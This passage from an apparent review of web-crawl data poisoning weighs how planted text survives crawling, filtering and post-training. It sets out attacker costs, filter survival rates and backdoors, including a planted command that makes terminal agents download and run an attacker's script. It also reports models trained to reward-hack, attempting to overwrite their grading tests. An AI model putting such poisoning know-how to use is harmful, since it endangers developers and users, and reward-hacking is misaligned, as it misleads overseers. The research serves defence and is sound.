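Here d(v,u) is the number of links that separate site v from site u. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and so on. If an attacker sets up 1,000 new sites that all link to one another, each gets only 999 points from the others. A site five links away from 50 million others gets 10 million points. This is why Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes harmonic centrality as harder to manipulate than PageRank, an older measure that groups of interlinked spam sites can inflate. However, the score doesn't measure whether a site's text is honest.

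None of these explanations includes a site's age as a criterion. Age probably helps indirectly, because a site collects links over time. Common Crawl gives its own website as an example. Its crawler kept very few of the site's pages in 2020, and more as the site became more popular. New sites' pages may also be harder for the crawler to find. In 2018, Common Crawl looked for new addresses in the feeds and sitemaps (lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers) of sites it had already visited, and only among the 60 million highest-ranking domains. According to a participant in the thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, the crawler follows sitemap links only for domains it treats as important, and then only some of them.

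Still, Common Crawl does include obscure and recent pages. In its June 2026 crawl, 479 million pages (23%) had addresses it had never visited before. Some opponents of AI use tools that feed crawlers useless or faulty text. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of these tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. That is more than twice the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, although a page in Common Crawl still has to pass a developer's filters before it reaches a model.

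Site owners can also block crawlers. Zhang and colleagues report that by July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. They also cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, an older web dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which owners state what crawlers may visit, and tries not to overload servers, so highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawls.

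Blocking makes comments on the affected sites useless to an attacker, but it doesn't affect sites the attacker owns. Developers' own crawlers may also use different rules than Common Crawl to choose pages.

### The cost of many sites and the risk of exposure

Three addresses were enough to put 564 documents into Common Crawl, so an attacker may not need many sites. More sites could still help, because Common Crawl limits how much it takes from each domain, a developer's block list can remove a whole site at once, and a single complaint to a hosting company can take a site offline. Text that the crawler has already saved stays in the archive, so a site that disappears after a few months may still be useful to the attacker.

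Carlini and colleagues don't measure the cost of this route, and they leave the practical costs of many attacks to later research. If, for illustration, a domain name and a share of a rented server cost $15 a year, a thousand sites would cost $15,000 a year. If a crawl collected ten pages from each site, the attacker would have 10,000 pages in Common Crawl. Ten pages per site is a guess, and a new site that no other site links to might contribute none.

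The attacker also has to fill the sites with pages. Developers remove near-identical pages, as the Olmo 3 team did, so each page needs substantially different text around the poison. Language models can write this text cheaply, so links from established sites are probably harder to obtain than the pages.

Running many sites leaves traces that investigators can use to connect the sites, such as batch registrations, shared servers, a reused page design or links between them. Investigators used such signs to connect the Pravda network of pro-Russian news sites. Anyone can also search Common Crawl's public maps of links for suspicious clusters, and Common Crawl's archive preserves the poisoned pages as evidence.

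Developers' filters are much less likely to detect that sites share an owner. Graf and colleagues note that current pipelines mostly judge each document separately. A thousand sites with one owner could therefore pass as unrelated sources. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the defence would still fail if nobody checked whether the sites were independent.

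### Stealth pretraining seeding

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *PermaFrost-Attack*, describe an attack they call stealth pretraining seeding, in which the attacker spreads many small, harmless-looking fragments across scattered, obscure sites. Crawlers would collect the fragments, other sites would copy them, and a future model would learn from them during pretraining. The researchers argue that filters would miss the fragments because each is so small and ordinary, and that the resulting behaviour would stay hidden until a trigger appeared.

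The team did not test any of that route, from setting up websites to crawling, filtering and pretraining. They fine-tuned six existing models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on pairs of examples. In each pair, one example showed the model refusing a harmful request, and the other showed the same request with an artificial trigger added, followed by a harmful answer. They acknowledge that fine-tuning is a stand-in, which they used because they consider experiments at pretraining scale infeasible. That is true of the largest commercial models, but Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both ran poisoned pretraining on smaller ones.

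Fine-tuning on matched pairs also poorly simulates training on small fragments scattered across web pages. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps with 16 examples each, so a model could process as many as 24,000 examples, presumably about half of them with the trigger. The attacker in the scenario would get far fewer examples with the trigger into the training data and could not control the text around them.

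The results are weak even as evidence of an ordinary backdoor. Kumar and colleagues gave each model the same prompts with and without the trigger and recorded whether it refused. Depending on the model, adding the trigger turned a refusal into a harmful answer for 12% to 24% of the prompts and a harmful answer into a refusal for 15% to 27%. The published percentages are consistent with 33 prompts per model, which would mean 40 changes towards harmful answers and 39 towards refusals across all six models, or almost no net effect. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, which alone could cause changes in both directions.

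The authors attribute the reversals to inconsistencies in the training data. They also argue that an attack can be serious without working on every model. That is a fair point about attacks in general, but it does not explain why the trigger led to more refusals than harmful answers in three of the six models.

Much of the study examines whether such backdoors can be detected by tracking how a model's predictions change from one internal layer to the next. The patterns with and without the trigger differed when the model refused without the trigger but complied when it was present. They largely overlapped when the model gave the same kind of response both times. The measurements therefore seem to distinguish refusing from complying, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger could not use them alone to find a dormant backdoor.

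Several broader claims are supported only by argument. Kumar and colleagues describe politically or ethically slanted fragments that would supposedly pass through filtering and deduplication unnoticed, and questions that would bring out the planted reasoning. They do not name a model they trained on these fragments or report a success rate.

They also leave a difficulty in their scenario unresolved. Obscure sites attract little attention from investigators, but they also have few links, so Common Crawl takes few or none of their pages. Researchers could test this directly by putting harmless, recognisable texts on a set of new websites and counting how many appear in later crawls. The closest existing count is the 564 documents that Zhang and colleagues found, but those came from addresses that people had publicised on Reddit, so the number may overstate what an attacker who avoids attention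 could achieve.

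## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. The Olmo 3 team kept about one web document in 80. Planted text has to get through the same curation pipeline, so its chances of surviving depend on what each step tests.

### The steps of a curation pipeline

Extraction has to separate a page's main text from menus, cookie notices and layout code. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced a pipeline called DCLM, which the Olmo 3 team later followed closely. In its tests, models trained on text from either of two extraction programs scored at least 2.5 points higher on the study's benchmarks than models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text files. When an attacker posts a comment on someone else's page, this step determines whether the comment is kept as main text or removed.

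Many pipelines then filter by language. A small classifier estimates how likely a document is to be in the language the developer wants, and the pipeline removes documents that score below a cut-off, which was 65% for English in Olmo 3's pipeline. Zhang and colleagues found that only 28.1% of a raw Common Crawl sample was in English, so an English filter removes a lot of text.

Rule-based filters measure properties of a document such as its length, repetition and proportion of symbols. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), most modern pipelines take these rules from Gopher, an earlier language model project. The rules work well against noise, but *FLUX* (2026) argues that developers need a learned classifier to remove "semantically weak content", which is well-formed but of little use to a model.

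Developers increasingly rely on learned quality classifiers, which score each document based on examples of text the developer considers good, such as educational pages. *Blu-WERP* cites the Nemotron-CC pipeline, whose developers stopped applying the traditional filtering rules to text their classifiers had already selected. They kept more text, and their models performed as well as before.

Developers remove duplicates partly so that models memorise less, and this also limits what an attacker can gain by pasting the same text in many places. But Ettinger and colleagues treat a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. They also repeated some of the best-graded documents, so a poisoned document that received a high grade could appear in the training data more than once.

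Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them.

All of these steps assess a text's form or its resemblance to other texts. Checking whether a claim is true would require outside evidence, and a text may show no sign of its author's hostile purpose. A few pipelines do try to grade accuracy. *CORTEX* (2026) lists factual accuracy among the qualities that its pipeline assesses and that DCLM and the older C4 do not. But a poisoned document need not contain a false statement. In the blue-teapot example, the poison would be a request that includes an odd phrase, plus an ordinary answer and a good soup recipe.

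Filters also differ within a single pipeline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that sorts web pages by subject before filtering, so that rules written for ordinary prose do not discard technical text. The pipeline then filters each group differently, and one group does not go through a learned classifier.

### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues estimated the three-part product introduced earlier for an attacker who posts comments. They took the pages with comment sections from their sample of 181,857 and replaced the comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words. Then they ran the altered pages through the curation tools behind Olmo 3.

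| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Over the whole chain, a page has about a 0.13% chance of being included, or one in 750 (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). The percentages for each stage can be multiplied because each applies only to pages that passed the stage before.

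Deduplication made no difference in this test, but it may in a real pipeline, because the sampled pages came from a single crawl. A developer who combines many crawls will often have several versions of the same page, some saved before the attacker posted the comment. If deduplication software treats these versions as near-copies, it may keep only one without the comment.

Planted text passed the filters almost as often as genuine text. Pages with planted comments passed all three filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The comparison with the web as a whole is rougher. The rules and the English filter together passed 11.6% of the pages with planted comments, while the corresponding step for Olmo 3 kept 15.4% of all documents.

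A likely reason is that the filters score the whole page, of which a short comment is only a small part. This would also explain why survival did not increase significantly when the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters. An attacker who uses this method may therefore gain little from having the developer's exact tools. Graf and colleagues still expect developers who publish their data tools to be more exposed, because attackers could use that information in other ways. They are also concerned about languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the text.

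At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to cover about 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Only about 6,300 of the crawled pages would have comment sections. But many comment sections require an account. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comments, the researchers found that 84,429 (23%) had forms open to anyone. If an attacker could use only those forms, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would need roughly 820,000 crawled pages. Both page counts are within Graf and colleagues' range of 100,000 to 1 million.

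The target of 250 documents doesn't fit comments well, though. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so it would take more than 30 to match the length of one document. Longer comments full of random tokens would also be less likely to pass the filters than the fluent ones in this test. Nobody has shown that 250 short, fluent comments can install a backdoor. In their training runs, Graf and colleagues tested only a planted preference, which needs no trigger.

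Moderators and spam filters, which the simulation left out, would lower the estimate. The researchers also used only one pipeline, and a different crawler or pipeline could raise or lower the estimate.

Advertisements fail as a way to plant text even when the crawler runs a page's scripts, which fill the empty ad slots. The researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts. About three-quarters of the slots then held content from another site, which browsers keep separate from the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but on inspection this was automatic topic suggestions and stray code, not anything an advertiser had written.

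### What rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, using more than 250 poisoned documents for each of four types of attack. Random characters placed after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated an earlier passage word for word survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

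The results for harmful answers matter most for backdoors. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A model trained on the rewritten text would therefore get the harmful answers mostly without the trigger, and would be unlikely to learn to associate the two. Other artificial triggers that the researchers tried survived at similar or lower rates. They did not test triggers made of ordinary words, which a paraphrase might preserve more often.

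Rewriting is therefore a stronger defence against backdoors with artificial triggers than against propaganda. It helps only if the developer trains on the paraphrase instead of the original. It also takes far more compute than a rule or a small classifier, because a language model has to process every document.

### What happened to the output of real tools

Zhang and colleagues measured survival by tracing the output of anti-AI tools rather than simulating an attack. Two of the tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which lead crawlers through endless generated pages to waste their time. Another, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. As far as the study shows, none of this material contains a trigger, so the results indicate how pipelines handle bad text in general.

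The 564 documents that Common Crawl captured between January and June 2026 came from three of the eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five contributed none, for ordinary reasons. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text only after a browser ran its scripts.

Common Crawl had also saved 4,353 distinct tool-generated documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. Nobody had disclosed these sites in the Reddit posts the researchers collected, so Common Crawl can capture a site that hasn't been publicized there. However, a software developer's documentation site probably has more incoming links than a site an attacker has just set up.

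Far less reached a finished dataset. The researchers looked for the Nepenthes maze in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. They searched the more than 443 million documents that came from two of the crawls and found one maze page. The crawl that captured it had captured 34 maze pages in total, and the team's reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3% of such pages, so about one would be expected to remain. FineWeb's language filter had rated this page as English with 98.5% confidence, although its sentences made no sense.

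They then ran larger samples through reconstructions of three text pipelines.

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pages from Common Crawl | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Raw pages that passed the language filter | 46.8% | 33.2% | not reported |
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages generated from web text | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

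Poison Fountain text survived more often than raw pages under C4 and FineWeb, mainly because many raw pages are not in English. Compared with pages that had already passed the language filter, it survived slightly more often under C4 and much less often under FineWeb. The DCLM figures are too low to compare closely because they correspond to about one Poison Fountain document and four raw pages.

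Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, and FineWeb's pipeline kept only 0.3% of 2,000 genuine technical documents. The low survival of Poison Fountain text under FineWeb therefore does not mean that the filters detected its errors. Learned classifiers were no better at telling good text from bad. DCLM's classifier, applied directly, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of genuine English pages.

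The home-made tarpit gives the clearest evidence that format matters more than correctness. FineWeb's filters let through 69.1% of the tarpit's archived pages. The researchers then rebuilt the pages, filled them with their own nonsense and changed one formatting feature at a time. The share that passed FineWeb's filters ranged from 0% to 91.9%, although the text was equally meaningless in every version.

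The filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of raw files from GitHub. Three annotators found errors in 66.5% of the 164 Poison Fountain code documents they examined and in 65.2% of those that the pipeline kept, so filtering barely changed the share with errors. These rates apply only if someone has put the code in public repositories, because StarCoder2 takes its code from there and not from web pages.

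Zhang and colleagues also tested poisoned texts from three published attacks, including two that make a language model misbehave when a trigger appears. The poisoned texts survived the pipelines at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same documents, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. These results are more relevant to backdoors than the tarpit results, although two of the three attacks were designed for fine-tuning or preference data, not web pages.

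### Poison that never contains its trigger

A developer who somehow knew an attacker's trigger could search the training data for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) describe a method, indirect data poisoning, that would defeat this search because neither the trigger nor the response appears in the data. They developed it to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data.

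Training on a text shifts a model's parameters in a particular direction. The researchers start with a secret prompt and a secret response and calculate the direction in which training on that pair would shift the parameters. They then use an optimisation program to find different text that shifts them in nearly the same direction. A model trained on enough of this substitute text can learn the secret pair without being trained on the pair itself.

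They tested the method by training models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of them poisoned. To check for the secret, they entered the prompt and recorded whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. A randomly chosen token would be among those 20 about once in 2,500 tries. For the largest model, the odds of doing this well by chance were about 1 in 10^55.

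That is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something, but an attacker needs more, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without ever appearing in an answer. Bouaziz and colleagues show examples of a model producing the secret response, but these responses were random sequences of at most ten tokens. The researchers did not teach a model to perform a harmful action, and they did not put their models through post-training.

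The method also requires more knowledge and computing than ordinary poisoning. The attacker needs to know the victim's tokenizer and have a trained model similar to the victim's. Poison that the researchers created with one size of model worked on the other sizes, but they did not test it on a model with a different tokenizer.

Simple filters are a more immediate obstacle. The method hides the trigger, but the optimised text reads like a jumble of unrelated words, and a publicly available quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every poisoned text as low quality. A paraphrasing model would probably also destroy the effect, which depends on the exact tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues expect that further work could make the text less conspicuous.

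### Defences inside the pipeline

Developers could look for poison directly, but this has worked poorly in tests on fine-tuning data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics, then tried three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge. Most set-ups found none of the poison. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that were correct. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the data itself, some of which assumed that the defender knew the exact attack, and concluded that poisoning can survive such defences.

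Poisoning is harder to detect in pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents were among Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents, a detector that wrongly flagged one genuine document in 10,000 would flag 315,000 genuine documents. The developer could delete everything flagged and lose very little genuine data, but couldn't tell from the flags whether anyone had attacked.

Checking for errors has similar problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify facts, test how programs behave and confirm that the software components named in code exist. But in their data, the last check would have flagged genuine code more often than Poison Fountain code (10.0% against 3.0%). They also asked six language models to find the errors that human annotators had marked. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Searching the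 web for known errors doesn't work either, because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request. Each error that the annotators confirmed occurred only once in 2,000 documents.

Graf and colleagues propose, but have not tested, defences that rely less on judging the text. One is to remove comments during extraction or filter them more strictly than the rest of the page. If the software recognised comments reliably, removing them would close this route almost completely, but the developer would also lose some useful discussions. The measure would not affect text on an attacker's own site.

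Provenance checks would consider where a text comes from, which filters that look only at a document's content ignore. A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or to sites with no established reputation. This would also penalise new and obscure sites that are legitimate, and would do the most harm in languages with few established sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public disclosures, such as the Reddit posts that led them to the tarpits, as a further signal. A block list based on such posts would catch activists who announce what they are doing, but it would have missed the two sites of Iocaine's developer, and a covert attacker would have no reason to announce anything.

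Graf and colleagues' third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and flag comments that appeared between crawls. Genuine comments also appear between crawls, so the flag alone is weak evidence that a comment was planted. Comparing snapshots would be more useful if developers accepted only comments that had stayed up for several months, which would give moderators time to delete spam. However, the method doesn't work for pages that are new to the crawler, because it needs an earlier copy.

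### What is known about private filters

Leading laboratories publish little about how they filter their data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content, mainly to increase transparency and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The template for these summaries does not focus on security, and the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a common minimal baseline.

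OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the model's training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens and included text from Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler. OpenAI names the same quality, duplicate and safety filters as it did for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. It may use keyword rules, comparison with known files and learned classifiers to remove illegal content. The summary gives no thresholds or removal rates and does not mention poisoning. Anthropic's notice about model training also lists gathering and filtering material as a stage of training.

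Other summaries from large developers are similarly vague. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades published summaries for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark both received C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C. The highest grades went to smaller developers such as Pleias. The lab also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which it could find none.

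A laboratory may well screen for poison without announcing it. This secrecy has some defensive value, since attackers can't test their text against filters that only the company can run, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the public estimates apply to commercial models. The three public text pipelines kept between 0.2% and 15.3% of the same raw pages, a 75-fold difference. The 0.13% that Graf and colleagues calculated for one open pipeline could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more for a private one.

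## Whether poison survives post-training the attacker knows nothing about

Poisoned text that gets past a developer's filters affects only the pretrained model. The backdoor still has to survive post-training, which an attacker on the web can rarely influence or inspect.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that the example answers become more probable. For N clean requests x, each with an answer y, it lowers the loss

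L(θ) = −(1/N) × sum of log p(y | x, θ)

where θ stands for the parameters. In the blue-teapot example, none of the clean requests contains the phrase. A model with the backdoor and a model without it can therefore give every example answer the same probability and have exactly the same loss, so nothing in the data favours the clean one. The same is true of preference training if no rated pair contains the trigger. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, but if no task mentions a blue teapot, the soup recipe never appears and the scoring program has nothing to penalise.

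Clean training can still remove a backdoor by accident, because the same parameters serve many purposes and changing them for one disturbs others. This probably explains why training on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated the backdoor that Souly and colleagues had fine-tuned into a Llama model. Training can also correct a backdoor directly if the trigger appears in clean data with a normal answer, which is a risk for an attacker who picks a common phrase.

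### The first tests

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models safety training. According to Zhang, Rando and colleagues in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), the main finding was that safety training on clean data may not overwrite a backdoor once it is in place. They say the experiment's main limitation is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data, and it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access.

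Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. One token in a thousand came from poisoned documents that imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. These documents used the chat formats of five existing models. Post-training used a different format, because a real attacker would not know which format to imitate. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training with clean helpfulness and safety data.

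| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the text of its prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Persisted, and in all but the smallest model leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
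| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

The attack on harmful requests failed because the models had never properly learned the behaviour, not because post-training removed it. The behaviour requires a coherent conversation, and with the trigger present the models often produced incoherent text. The researchers suggest that this payload needs more poison or a more capable model.

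They also tried smaller doses of the gibberish poison. A poison rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. That is a little over twice the total length of the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The simplest payload can therefore survive post-training at a dose not far above theirs, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

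### A planted command in an agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so a single memorised command gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, and turned them into command-line agents, whose output a terminal executes.

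The attacker cannot see the developer's post-training, which contains no poison. The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of terminal use, general conversation and safety, then does preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

The team compared the two kinds of trigger described earlier, a rare string that the attacker has to plant and an ordinary kind of file path that users at the targeted company would mention anyway. For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 new test prompts and gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt. They counted a try as a success if the output contained the planted command. They did not run the commands, but a language model judged a sample from each trigger and rated 98.5% of the commands from the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare one as working.

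The table gives the results for the finished agents at a poison rate of 0.1%. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
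| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

With the ordinary trigger, the largest agent issued the command in about half of single tries. The rare trigger worked far less often, and its successes were unevenly spread across prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance on each try, 32 tries would produce the command at least once on about 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%. The trigger must have worked fairly often on a few prompts and never on most of the others. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different tasks than from having one user repeat the same task.

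Post-training strengthened the backdoor. In the largest model, the 32-try success rate for the ordinary trigger rose from an average of 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It then changed little, to 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore badly underestimate the backdoor.

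The controls mostly support the claim that the trigger causes the behaviour. When the rare trigger was removed from the test prompts or replaced with a neutral identifier, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries. Agents trained without poison never issued it, but that control is easy to pass because a model that has never seen the attacker's web address would be very unlikely to guess it.

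The ordinary trigger worked just as well with file paths that did not appear in the poison, so the models had learned a general pattern. But its test prompts were requests to set up machines, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The test prompts for the rare trigger deliberately excluded such tasks, so part of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks and not the triggers. Testing set-up requests with unrelated file paths would show how much the agent's response depends on the path itself, but Hu and colleagues report no such test.

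### Smaller doses and longer post-training

The main result took about 500,000 poisoned documents, so Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-trigger experiment with fewer in the 4-billion-parameter model, running it once for each amount. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500, a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, it did so for 1.4% of prompts.

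That 1.4% is 14 prompts out of 1,000. In single tries the success rate was 0.07%, or roughly 22 of 32,000. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor probably survived. However, the success rate rose when the dose fell by a factor of 20, which is the opposite of what should happen, and the researchers attribute the rise to chance.

Five other runs used 250 documents, including one with the ordinary trigger in the largest model, and all five ended at 0%. The researchers did not test 2,500 documents with that trigger in that model. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents gave a success rate of 0.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 0% by the end.

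Another run suggests that results can vary widely even with hundreds of times more poison. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, with 50,000 poisoned documents containing the rare trigger, reached 20.8%. The best of the three main runs at that size had ten times as many poisoned documents but reached only 9.4%. An attacker who gets only one chance to poison a model can't count on the average result.

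The post-training in these experiments was also light by commercial standards. Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million supervised examples, roughly 16 times as many as in these experiments, after a midtraining stage that Hu and colleagues left out. More clean training might weaken the backdoor, or it might still have no effect on the trigger. Developers could find out by planting harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several doses, and checking which ones remain at the end of training, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest.

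### Why a stated rule outlasted imitated conversations

All the results from Hu and colleagues described so far come from documents that state as fact, in ordinary prose with no conversation to imitate, that a certain cue calls for a certain command. The team also tested the older approach of using imitated conversations in which a user mentions the trigger and the assistant answers with the command. With the same dose of these conversations, the largest finished agent issued the command on only 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, compared with 92.7% for stated rules. With the rare trigger, the figures were 0.0% and 10.5%.

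The researchers suggest that imitated conversations teach the model a habit of responding in a certain way, while a stated rule teaches it something about the world. Post-training then supplies a great many conversations with better responses, which work against the habit. It also trains the model to use its knowledge in tasks, but it doesn't correct a false belief that never comes up. In the harmless example, the prankster would write articles mentioning that blue-teapot orders come with a soup recipe, instead of conversations in which an assistant supplies one.

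Research on the internals of language models fits this explanation. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They copied internal values from a true statement into the processing of a false one and recorded where this changed the model's verdict, which indicates where the model stores the relevant fact. In the Llama models they tested, the maps of these locations were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. But the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests did change. They used simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and did not test backdoors.

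Beliefs taught through documents can also guide actions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 generated documents consistent with a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven. Most such beliefs also held up when a second model challenged them over several turns, though claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile. But the model had already been through post-training before this fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether planted beliefs would survive post-training.

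Two other studies tested that directly, and their results are less favourable to an attacker. In the preliminary study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained pretrained Claude models on documents about reward hacking, or cheating on a task to earn a high score. The documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more often, but realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite the tests that graded their code. Supervised training removed more of the effect than reinforcement learning did. The researchers think that's because supervised training uses answers from outside the model, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, which the documents have already influenced.

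*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested 6.9-billion-parameter models with much longer post-training, including 2.15 million conversations. Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the pretraining data. Before post-training, the model trained on these documents chose the harmful option 51% of the time in test scenarios based on the same material, compared with 45% for the model without extra documents. After post-training, it chose that option less often than the model without them. Documents about well-behaved AI had a lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without extra documents. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier for later training to target, though some other ways of adding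 documents about badly behaved AI did cause lasting harm.

Neither study used a trigger, and both tried to change a model's general behaviour, which ordinary post-training also routinely changes. The rule planted by Hu and colleagues applied only when a cue appeared, and their clean data did little or nothing to train it away. Stating something as fact is therefore probably not enough to make it survive post-training. It also helps the attacker if later training never covers the subject.

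An attacker who states a rule in ordinary prose needs to know less about the developer's pipeline than one who imitates conversations. Each developer marks the user's and the assistant's turns in its own way, and an attacker who imitates conversations has to guess that format. Writing in prose still requires some general knowledge, for example that agents issue commands in a standard language and what file paths the victims use, but much of this is the same across developers.

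It is still unknown how much using the wrong chat format weakens an attack. Hu and colleagues used 32 public chat formats for their imitated conversations and deliberately left out the developer's own, so their results don't show whether a matching format would have made that method work. The gibberish backdoor that Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested survived despite mismatched formats, which suggests that the payload also matters.

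### A planted preference that faded

Graf and colleagues planted a brand preference in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using short question-and-answer pairs that favoured, for example, Boeing over Airbus. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They measured the bias by checking how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

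The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure at a rate of 0.1%.

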